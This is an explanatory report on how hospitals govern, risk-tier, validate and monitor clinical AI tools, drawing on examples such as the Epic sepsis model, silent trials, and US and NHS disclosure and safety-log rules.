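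Cary and colleagues want every committee to explicitly include nurses, along with patients or their families. The National Academy of Medicine's code refers only to "clinicians", which in practice can mean doctors. Nurses enter much of the data that models use, and they often have to act on the output. The argument is sensible, though Cary and colleagues concede that few studies measure how much a tool improves when nurses help design it.

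Membership matters less if the committee can only advise. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2024) found that the final decision may rest with senior executives or with the individual department heads who buy the tools. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes an executive committee of hospital and medical school leaders at Stanford that reviews assessments every month and recommends which tools should advance. Its recommendations are influential because they also cover computing, technical staff and money, and a department will struggle to launch a tool that gets none of these.

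The National Academy's code does not assign these powers, so hospitals have to assign them in writing. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes that the committee approve the intended use, the eligible patients, the prohibited uses, the clinical owner, the monitoring measures and the procedure for updates. Hospitals must also give somebody on duty the authority to switch off a tool already in use, because a committee that meets monthly cannot deal with an alert that starts misfiring on a Friday night.

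Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* that a hospital in China's Hebei province had to suspend one of its AI services because nobody had decided who could authorise changes to the model.

### Five designs and their decision points

| Design | Points at which a tool can stop | Who decides | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | After the first half of the intake form; after a sub-committee's full review; at periodic review | Central committee | Nine applications, with ten deployments, two retirements and one tool rejected before use |
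| Duke | At checkpoints from development or purchase, through testing, to routine use | Oversight committee with three subcommittees | 52 models under oversight in 2022 |
| Stanford | After each of three stages: whether the tool is worth having, how to install it, what effect it has | Executive committee, then IT governance | Six first-stage assessments, two tools advanced |
| FAIR-AI | After screening, in-depth review or committee discussion | Data scientist and owner; committee for high-risk tools | About half of reviewed tools rated low-risk |
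| Hebei | Before activation; when responsibility is unclear | Dedicated medical AI laboratory within hospital governance | 18 months of documents and usage figures from one hospital |

Stanford considers economics first, in an assessment called FURM (Fair, Useful and Reliable AI Models) that can begin before a model exists. Software simulates how much good the tool would do given its accuracy and the number of staff free to act on its output. Financial analysts project the costs, and ethicists interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives. Of the six tools that Callahan and colleagues describe, three looked financially self-sustaining, including the two that advanced, and three needed outside money. A tool for spotting a type of heart attack in the emergency department did not advance because it would have affected only about 150 patients a year. A sepsis model covering about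 2,700 patients needed outside support because of the projected cost of missed cases.

Callahan and colleagues say that a tool does not have to pay for itself. But one of the two tools that advanced improves documentation and billing codes, and the ethical review identified a risk that it could raise patients' bills. A hospital that screens tools this way could end up favouring those that bring in revenue. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* criticises FURM for setting no specific performance test that a model must pass.

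Wisconsin puts more weight on local testing. Its rules require validation on the health system's own live data, both for vendor models and for those built by its own staff. The committee also expects tools to become unnecessary even while they still work. One model predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its regular staffing and retired the model, though it still worked properly.

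At Duke, teams have to plan for a tool's possible withdrawal before launch. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form for its fast track, requires a check of the tool on a small, representative group of patients, a training plan, a monitoring plan, and criteria for updating or withdrawing the tool. The team brings a current monitoring report to a later checkpoint. *AEGIS*, which promotes a rival system with automatic thresholds, describes Duke's monitoring as periodic human review with no specified method for detecting drift. That is a fair description of committee review, but a hospital could add automatic checks to it.

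The Hebei framework is a different sort of thing. Tian and colleagues went through 17 documents from their own hospital, looking for conflicts and delays and how managers resolved them. They derived six "modules":

- a permanent unit that owns the AI work
- governed data and computing
- regulatory approval and clear accountability before activation
- defined roles for clinical and technical staff
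- a route for extending a tool to other departments
- oversight for as long as the tool is in use

These are mostly conditions for keeping a tool running, and few of them are points at which anyone could refuse it.

Tian and colleagues also argue that hospitals develop the capacity to govern AI by using it, and that many pilots fail because they end before the conflicts that would force someone to take charge. Experience at Wisconsin partly supports this, since Liao and colleagues doubt they could have justified a central committee if several tools hadn't already needed one. Cary and colleagues want the committee in place before a hospital selects or pilots anything. The two positions can be reconciled. A hospital can add sub-committees and forms as it learns, but patients bear the risk in the meantime, so before a tool is first used on a patient, someone should at least have the authority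 to approve updates and to stop it.

The published accounts cannot show which design works best. Each was written by people who work for the health system it describes, and most of what they report is counts of activity. For example, Hebei's pre-consultation chatbot, which takes a patient's history before an outpatient visit, completed more than 24,000 interactions. That shows the service lasted, but Tian and colleagues say it does not measure clinical effectiveness.

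### Sorting requests by risk

No committee can examine every tool equally closely, so most designs sort tools into tiers. The example rule below has four: low, moderate, high and critical. It is not any hospital's policy, but it uses considerations that recur in published schemes.

1. Take the most serious harm that a wrong output could plausibly cause. If it is minor, the tool is low-risk and the sorting ends there. If it is temporary but needs treatment, start at moderate. If it is death or lasting injury, start at high.
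2. Move up one tier if the system acts before a person approves.
3. Move up one tier if a clinician cannot readily check the output. Critical is the ceiling.

| Tool | Starting tier | Acts before approval? | Hard to check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-drafting tool, clinician signs each note | Moderate: an error in the record can mislead later care | No | No: the clinician was in the room | Moderate |
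| Sepsis alert | High: a missed case can be fatal | No | Yes: a missed case produces no output to check | Critical |
| Ordering agent, physician approves each order | High: a wrong drug or dose can kill | No | No: drug and dose are on the screen | High |

The alert ranks above the agent because of the cases it misses. Staff can check a false alarm within minutes, but they can catch a missed case only through their own vigilance. The agent would move up to critical if it placed orders by itself, or if the hospital found physicians approving nearly everything it proposed within seconds.

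The starting tiers depend on judgement. A note that omits an allergy could kill someone, and a stricter committee would start the drafting tool at high. Published schemes also disagree about this kind of tool. *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance*, which scores tools numerically on three dimensions and has five tiers, lists medical transcription software as an example of low risk. *Large language models in healthcare* puts documentation that needs a clinician's signature in its moderate tier, though its requirements are provisional because 89% of the studies it reviewed were benchmarks or simulations. FAIR-AI, read literally, makes any tool that records people high-risk. The schemes disagree partly about what counts as harm, since FAIR-AI considers privacy as well as clinical error.

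Wells and colleagues chose not to use a numerical score. They argue that the data needed for a reliable score rarely exist, and that a weighted total can hide one serious danger behind several good marks. The rule above avoids the second problem because a favourable answer never lowers the tier.

### Hospitals without a data science team

All five designs come from large organisations. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in the wider literature. Most of the frameworks it reviewed (35 according to the abstract, 29 in the results) assume a large academic health system with specialists in data science, statistics and record-system integration. Many community hospitals have analysts who produce quality reports but nobody who builds models, and some rent their record system from another organisation.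 The frameworks also contain relatively little on evaluating outside products, which is the main task for a hospital that builds nothing itself.

Hussein and colleagues propose a maturity model that hospitals can use to rate their own AI governance. Each of its five levels sets standards in seven areas: organisational structure, defining the problem, choosing outside products, developing models, validating them, putting them into use, and monitoring.

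| Level | What a hospital has |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | No formal structure; reliance on the vendor's claims; problems come to light when users report them |
| 2. Defined | A basic committee, written criteria for choosing products, regular reviews |
| 3. Established | A committee with clear decision rights, its own validation including checks for bias, monitoring with thresholds for intervention |
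| 4. Advanced | An executive in charge of AI, substantial in-house development, real-time monitoring |
| 5. Leading | Research and methods that set standards for other hospitals |

The weakest area determines a hospital's level, so a hospital with an excellent committee and thorough validation but no live monitoring cannot reach level 3. This rule is stricter than averaging the scores, and it suits safety work because good validation does not compensate for a failure that nobody notices. Departments can also score themselves separately, so radiology might be at level 4 in a hospital at level 2.

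The model is less clear about the level a hospital needs before it uses AI on patients. Level 2 is described as the ideal minimum for systems with deployed AI, but level 3 is labelled "production deployment". There is also no evidence yet that reaching a higher level makes care safer. Hussein and colleagues say that few frameworks of any kind have been tested for effectiveness, and they call for randomised trials.

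The practical remedy for small hospitals is to borrow expertise. Wells and colleagues suggest regional partnerships to which a hospital could send its high-risk cases. Outside companies can also supply technical skill, though Hussein and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a membership body, have produced guidance that hospitals can adapt.

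### Tools that nobody submitted

A committee can review only what it knows about. Liao and colleagues are confident that Wisconsin's committee sees models built in-house and products marketed as algorithms, but they acknowledge that it may miss AI inside a broader product. For example, a routine update to a record system already under contract may add a predictive score or drafting feature, with no purchase to prompt a request for review.

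An update can also move an approved tool into a higher tier. Under the illustrative rule above, Oracle's note-drafting agent moved from moderate to high risk when it began to draft orders. A hospital that had approved it for notes then needed to decide whether to approve it for orders, and an inventory listing only the product's name would not have prompted that decision.

One remedy is to attach the AI review to a process that software changes must already go through. Stanford's IT department manages all the hospital's applications, keeps the record of deployed AI systems and uses FURM assessments when it approves projects. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes that new versions, altered data feeds and redesigned workflows trigger a reassessment in proportion to the change. A broad definition of AI also helps. FAIR-AI covers administrative tools, whereas Wisconsin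 excludes models with no clear connection to clinical care.

*Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support* argues that hospitals should not have to manage this alone. It proposes that regulators oversee the hospitals and record-system vendors that develop decision support together, because regulators could not keep up with reviewing every algorithm separately. This oversight would cover the vendor's internal procedures, which a hospital committee usually cannot inspect. It would also give regulators a new class of organisation to supervise.

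Staff use of personal chatbot accounts is harder to control. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a public chatbot through a personal login makes no request, signs no contract and changes no hospital software, so the use won't appear on an intake form or be noticed by the IT department. The hospital may also have no agreement with the chatbot company to protect the data. It can forbid the practice and block the sites on its network, but staff can still use them on personal phones. Providing an approved tool that does the same job well is probably more effective, because it gives staff much less reason to use others. The problem gets worse when a committee takes a year to approve such a tool.

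### Committees that take too long

Hospital leaders and developers told Wells and colleagues that a bureaucratic review could leave the health system behind the market. A queue can form when a review team has limited capacity. In 2024, Stanford's team could complete one assessment a month, and each of the three stages counted as an assessment, so it could take four tools a year through all three. The team planned to have two assessments under way at any time. By Little's law (the average number of jobs in progress equals the completion rate multiplied by the average time per job), each assessment would take about two months. A tool that went through the stages one after another would need about six months, plus any wait for the monthly meeting.

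Hospitals have tried several ways to shorten this:

- FAIR-AI keeps low-risk tools away from the committee, which has spared about half of those reviewed a longer examination.
- Duke's fast track accepts a brief summary and a small chart review as evidence.
- Stanford ran a partial assessment, limited to ethics, for a tool that used GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, so that it could proceed to a pilot.
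- Wisconsin has an abbreviated process for tools that were in use before the committee existed.

Each of these shortcuts trades some scrutiny for speed. Half the tools passed FAIR-AI's screen, but the pass rate does not show whether the screen was right about them. A hospital could find out by giving a random sample of them the full review. Stanford's shortcut is the most debatable, because a drafted reply can contain a clinical error and an ethics review is not designed to measure how often that happens.

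Some of the delay comes mainly from missing evidence and information rather than from committees. Wells and colleagues found that many products arrived without enough evidence to support their use and needed research or a pilot first. They want screening staff to be able to reject incomplete requests immediately, because reviews slow down when hospital employees have to search for information the vendor should have supplied.

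## Testing a system before it is used on patients

When a product arrives with too little evidence, the hospital has to ask the vendor for more tests or run them itself. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* gives a typical order of testing, from tests on the developer's own data to a randomised trial. The table below adds a step for testing on the hospital's own past records.

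| Test | What goes in | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | The data behind the model, reused by resampling | Whether the model learned more than the quirks of those data | Performance on other hospitals' patients |
| External validation | Patients from another period or other hospitals | Whether performance carries over | Performance at hospitals outside the study |
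| Local validation | The hospital's own past records | Local accuracy and a suitable alert threshold | Whether live data arrive complete and on time |
| Silent trial | Live data, with the output hidden from those giving care | Accuracy, reliability and timing in the real system | How staff respond to the output |
| Small supervised live use | A few clinicians and their patients, under close checking | Usability, overrides, over-reliance, early safety problems | Whether patients fare better |
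| Comparative trial | Patients or wards with and without the system, preferably assigned at random | The effect on care and outcomes | Whether the effect holds elsewhere or for a later version |

Products on the market have reached very different stages of this sequence. Among the eye-imaging systems listed in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the best evidence for IDx-DR is a randomised trial, while for OphtAI it is a study of past images. The review found no peer-reviewed literature on DeepDee.

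### Internal and external validation

A model usually appears to perform best on the data used to build it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using the records of 20,207 trauma patients to predict death within 28 days from 14 variables, ten of which were pure noise. A model built on all the records had an AUROC of 0.815. Models built on small samples and tested on those same samples had AUROCs from 0.7 to just under 1.

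Bootstrapping corrects for the overstated performance that results from testing a model on the data used to build it. The developer draws many random samples from the original data, putting each patient back after each draw, and builds a model on each sample. The developer then tests each model on its own sample and on the original data. The average gap between the two results is called the optimism, and the developer subtracts it from the original model's score. Collins and colleagues advise against the more familiar method of setting aside a random part of the data for testing, because it leaves less data for both building and testing the model, and a developer can keep re-splitting the data until the result looks good.

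External validation tests a model on patients from a later period or another place, where it usually scores lower. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found that only a third of the studies it reviewed had tested their models on outside data, where the AUROC often dropped by 0.05 to 0.1. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that no study can settle for good whether a model works elsewhere, and that researchers should keep testing models in many places. Buyers of a "validated" product should therefore ask where, when and on how many patients it was tested.

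### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it properly. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 past hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis.

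Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had learned to predict sepsis that doctors already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

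Epic disputed the findings. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports the company's response that the researchers had picked a low threshold in a hypothetical set-up, and that real hospitals tune the threshold to the staff who will answer the alerts. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The threshold argument is weak, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and at a higher threshold the model would have missed even more cases than the two thirds it did miss. The point about the 183 patients is stronger, since they had not received antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of them.

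Later studies mostly matched Michigan's findings on the first model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

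Epic's second version, from 2022, is a different kind of model that hospitals can refit to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the new one was better on every measure at all four health systems. When each was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old. To test a major objection to the first model, the researchers also counted only scores from before clinicians first appeared to suspect sepsis, and the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis, depending on the site. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

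### Prevalence and sample size in local validation

The arithmetic of local validation is easier to follow with an invented example. A hospital has 20,000 admissions a year, 5% of them with sepsis, and its sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The second column shows the same alert in a hospital of the same size where only 2% of admissions have sepsis.

| Per year (invented) | 5% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
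|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1,000 | 400 |
| True alerts | 800 | 320 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 80 |
| False alerts | 1,900 | 1,960 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 14% |

Roughly three in ten flagged patients at the first hospital have sepsis, compared with one in seven at the second. A vendor's positive predictive value from a large referral centre is therefore a poor guide for a community hospital.

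The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group of patients, but they often differ. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of Epic's model at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% compared with 0.7%), so alerts would have been right more often in the older group if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. But specificity was 68% in the older group and 99% in the younger, so alerts were right 14% of the time in the older group, compared with 23% in the younger. A hospital can use the calculation for a first estimate, but it has to measure how often alerts are actually right.

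How many patients does that take? *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the standard formula. The number of patients with the condition needed to measure sensitivity is

n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) ÷ L²

where Se is the expected sensitivity, L is the acceptable margin of error on either side, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For the invented alert, with a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives

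n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 246 patients with sepsis.

The number of admissions needed is the number of cases divided by the prevalence. At 5% prevalence the hospital needs roughly 4,900 admissions, or about three months' worth. At 2% it needs 12,300, which takes more than seven months. The margin matches the advice in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025), which suggests a confidence interval no more than 10 points wide in total. The paper also calls for enough patients to measure calibration and discrimination, so 246 cases may not be enough. Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed.

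Positive predictive value is quicker to measure. The invented hospital needs about 2,400 admissions, or six weeks, to reach the same margin by Whittle and colleagues' formula. It can therefore estimate how often the alert is wrong well before it can estimate how many cases the alert misses. Counting the misses also takes more work, because somebody has to look for sepsis among the patients the alert never flagged.

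Small hospitals need longer to collect enough cases. One with 4,000 admissions a year and the same 5% prevalence has 200 cases annually and would need about 15 months to reach 246. Large hospitals have the same problem with subgroups. If a group makes up a tenth of admissions at the invented hospital and has sepsis at the average rate, a full year yields 100 cases and a margin of 8 points either way. Reaching 246 cases takes two and a half years.

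In the Tufts data, the alert caught 63% of sepsis cases in White patients and 60% in Black patients, and the researchers describe performance as similar across racial groups. But there were only 77 cases among Black patients, so the margin of error is about 11 points and there could still be a substantial gap. For patients under 34, the alert caught only 35% of 54 cases. The margin there is about 13 points, but the shortfall is too large to be explained by chance. A small sample can reveal a serious failure, but it can't show that the alert works equally well for two groups. A hospital with few cases can pool its results with those of neighbouring hospitals, or publish them with the wide margin and continue collecting cases.

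### Silent trials

Past records are tidier than live data, which arrive late, incomplete or in an unexpected format. A silent trial runs a fixed version of the system on live data. *STEP* (2026) lists four things the hospital can measure in such a trial: model performance, software reliability, data availability, and whether predictions come early enough to act on. It cites a review that found 75 silent trials of medical AI in 16 countries.

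A kidney model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto shows why silent trials are worth the effort. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which of them will need surgery for a blockage. It had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. In the silent trial, its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and it labelled every kidney as blocked (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*).

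The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than the original group and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adding age and side to the model barely helped. Then the team noticed that the original images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where its AUROC was 0.91. The second trial is stronger evidence than the recovery in the first, because the team had used the first set of patients to find the fault. Specificity was still only 54%, so nearly half of the unblocked kidneys would have raised a false alarm.

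Silent trials can also test the rules around a model. Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it fires, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the number of alerts. Researchers at Tufts simulated an eight-hour mute while Epic's score was running silently, and the AUROC, calculated per prediction, fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The researchers suggest that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis muted later alerts that would have mattered. Tufts had not refitted the model to its own patients, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere, but a hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the mute first.

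In England, hospitals can use the test results directly in the paperwork that NHS standards require. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a chest X-ray tool that ran with its output hidden from radiologists while the hospital used that output to choose settings and prepare the DCB0160 safety case.

A silent trial also keeps alerts from prompting the orders that later count as signs of sepsis, because nobody giving care sees the alerts. A hospital that already depends on an older alert loses part of this benefit. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic models silently, but their hospitals needed a working alert for patient care.

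### Live use and comparative trials

Once staff see the output, the hospital is testing people and software together. It can sensibly start with a few trained users, a short period and a second check on every decision. Utah's first phase similarly has a practitioner authorise every renewal. The hospital records how often staff override the system, how often they follow it when it is wrong, and how much of their time it takes.

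Published examples are scarce. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found 18 studies of clinical AI after development, and only some of them covered live use. Reported problems included signs of automation bias, extra work, and tools that did not fit how staff worked. Most of the live evidence came from radiology in rich countries, so a hospital testing a ward alert will find little to compare its results with.

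Only a comparison with patients treated without the system can show that it helps. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should work backwards from the patient outcome they want, and use cheaper tests to decide which models to put through an expensive trial. High accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to benefit patients. For example, an accurate sepsis alert does nothing for a patient whose doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

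A weak model can also help. *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of Epic's first sepsis model in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The trial randomly assigned 598 patients to usual care alone or with an alert, which consisted of a flag in the record and a message to the department's pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the usual-care group.

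The same model missed two thirds of cases in Michigan. It may have worked better in Cleveland, since Wong and colleagues later found AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 across the four health systems they studied. Sending the alert to a pharmacist, who could get the drug to the patient faster, probably helped too. The trial was small and took place in one department, so it doesn't show that the model works in general. But its result does mean that a hospital should test the alert together with the response it plans, and that a poor AUROC alone is not enough to determine whether patients would benefit.

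### Testing tools that generate text

A draft note can be worded in many ways and still be good, so testers usually score it against a rubric of weighted criteria, like those clinicians wrote for Hyperscribe. The weighting means that a missed drug allergy lowers the score more than a clumsy sentence does.

A fixed set of test cases lets a developer compare versions fairly. But if the cases are public, the model may have been trained on them. Test cases also tend to be more orderly than real consultations, in which people interrupt one another and change their minds.

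Clinicians can't mark thousands of outputs after every update, so developers often have a second language model apply the rubric. This is reasonable only if the grader agrees with clinicians. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 health conversations. Its grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

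That is encouraging, but the standard is fairly modest because the physicians often disagreed. Overall agreement can also mislead. If 95% of notes record allergies correctly, a grader that passes every note agrees with clinicians 95% of the time and catches none of the errors. A hospital should ask what share of the failures found by clinicians were also found by the grader.

Invented facts and omissions need separate tests. A clinician finds invented facts by checking that each sentence of an AI-written note has a basis in the transcript, and finds omissions by checking that each relevant statement in the transcript reached the note. Doctors did both checks in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% were invented. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 3.45% were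 wrongly left out of the notes.

The doctors rated an error as major if it could affect diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By that measure, 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions were major, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 major errors, compared with 84 for inventions. Omissions are also harder to catch, because the clinician who signs the note sees nothing wrong in it. These are averages over 18 experiments with different prompts and set-ups, so they do not give the error rate of any one product. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells such a tool.

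Hospitals can adapt the silent trial to chatbots. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes how Singapore General Hospital did this for a chatbot that advises on preparing patients for surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors first made each decision in the usual way. They then put their question to the chatbot and recorded whether its answer matched what they had agreed with the senior physician. The chatbot could not influence that decision, but users might remember its answer when they saw a similar patient. Matching the senior physician is also weaker evidence than being correct, because the physician could be wrong.

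### What the reporting standards require

Four reporting standards cover most of the sequence. They set out what researchers should publish, and none of them has a pass mark.

- **TRIPOD+AI** applies to studies that build or test a prediction model, so it covers internal, external and local validation. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, ask researchers to describe the data, the model and how they built it, to justify the sample size, and to report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups.
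- **DECIDE-AI** applies to early live use. The checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers must describe the intended patients and users, current practice, and the system's place in the care pathway. They also report on safety and human factors.
- **SPIRIT-AI** applies to the protocol of a comparative trial. Before the trial starts, researchers describe the planned system, the workflow, and how they will handle its inputs and outputs, as *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains.
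- **CONSORT-AI** applies to the report of the finished trial and adds 14 items to the general standard for randomised trials, according to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Researchers have to explain what skills users needed, how people and the system worked together, and what went wrong in the error cases.

None of the four was written specifically for silent trials. TRIPOD+AI is suitable for reporting the accuracy results but includes little about late data or software failures. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) calls the lack of evidence on local performance a major gap in the research.

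Researchers follow CONSORT-AI fairly well even when they don't mention it. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the requirements, though only ten said they had used the standard. Researchers often left out the version of the algorithm, among other details. This is one of the worst omissions for a buyer, because a hospital can't tell whether such a trial tested the product it is about to install or one the developer has since replaced.

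## From test results to a monitoring plan: documents, contracts and thresholds

A test result can serve as a baseline only for the version of the algorithm that produced it. If a trial report omits the version, the buyer and the staff who later monitor the system cannot tell whether the results apply to the version in use. Monitoring staff have usually not run the tests, and the testers may work for another organisation, so someone has to write down the findings and hand them over. The handover should include at least the following.

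| Information | Who has it first | How monitoring staff use it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Developer | To notice when staff use the system for other patients or decisions |
| Training population | Developer | To pick out local patient groups that the model has seen little of |
| Known failures | Developer and testers | To decide which errors to look for first |
| Baseline | The hospital's testers | To judge whether performance has changed |
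| Version number | Developer | To tell drift from the effect of an update |
| Remaining hazards | Developer, then the hospital's safety staff | To know which risks staff have to control themselves |

The handover should also include small details. For example, a line about image file formats would keep the next hospital from repeating the failure of the first silent trial of the kidney model in Toronto.

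### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the American health department, runs a certification programme for patient-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. In late 2023 ONC finalised what The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified software.

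Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to give users 31 "source attributes" of the tool, a list often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes cover the tool's developer and funding, intended purpose and patients, known risks, training data, validation results, and maintenance and monitoring plans. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label. Under the interpretation in ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, a record vendor that supplies another company's tool as part of its certified product must also provide that tool's card.

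The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, when a new rule called HTI-5 takes effect, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The proposed version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, with one of the revisions abolishing model cards. The final rule removes only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still abolishes model cards. Developers will also no longer have to keep the attributes up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

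ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility in its proposal. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), adds that lower barriers will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. The health department expects the whole rule, including the model card provisions, to save $1.55 billion.

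A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that model cards are read mainly by the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, which is a good answer to the complaint that clinicians ignore them. ONC could have stopped requiring that the card be shown inside the software but still required that it be given to the hospital. The lack of proven benefit is a weaker argument than it sounds, because the rule was in force for less than two years, which gave researchers little time to study it.

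Federal rules still require some developers to monitor their predictive tools, although Nonalgorithmic concludes that they no longer do. Makers of authorised devices must still run a quality system and report adverse events. Developers who want to stay outside device law also have a reason to disclose inputs, data and validation results, because the FDA recommends it. The largest loss is for predictive tools that are built into the health record and that the FDA does not review. An American hospital will get the information about those tools only if it asks.

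### How the NHS connects two hazard logs

English standards require the hospital to act on the safety information it receives from the developer. The developer keeps a hazard log under DCB0129, and the hospital keeps its own under DCB0160. Each lists the ways the software could contribute to harm, their causes, the measures that control them, and the risk that remains. The developer gives its log and safety case to the hospital, which adds hazards from its own set-up and working habits and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable there.

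For the invented sepsis alert, one hazard might appear in the two logs like this:

| | Developer's log | Hospital's log |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The alert does not fire for a patient with sepsis | The same |
| Causes | Missing laboratory values; patients unlike the training population | The laboratory returns blood counts late at night |
| Controls | The software marks any score that lacks inputs | Nurses continue their usual observations whatever the score |
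| Remaining risk | One case in five unflagged in the developer's tests | 200 of 1,000 cases a year unflagged |
| Follow-up | Collect reports from all customers | Measure sensitivity every quarter |

Some of the developer's controls work only if the hospital carries them out. For example, a mark on an incomplete score is useless if nurses don't know what it means, so the hospital has to train them. The hospital should also report what it finds to the developer. If it reports that slow blood tests delay the score, the developer can add the cause to its own log and warn other customers.

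The developer and the hospital each approve their own safety case, which is the weakness of the arrangement. The standards also set no accuracy threshold at which a hospital must act. A hospital should check which edition of the standards is in force before it adapts an older template.

### What to put in the contract

A purchase contract can require what the law does not. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the agreement and asking for them again with every model update. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, also suggests a model card, and the coalition offers a template. The guidance advises hospitals to ask how the vendor tested the tool for its intended use, how it checked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles local patients. Hospital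 and vendor should also agree during contracting who will monitor the tool. The guidance leaves the contract wording to hospitals, and that wording matters most for updates, data, audits and reporting.

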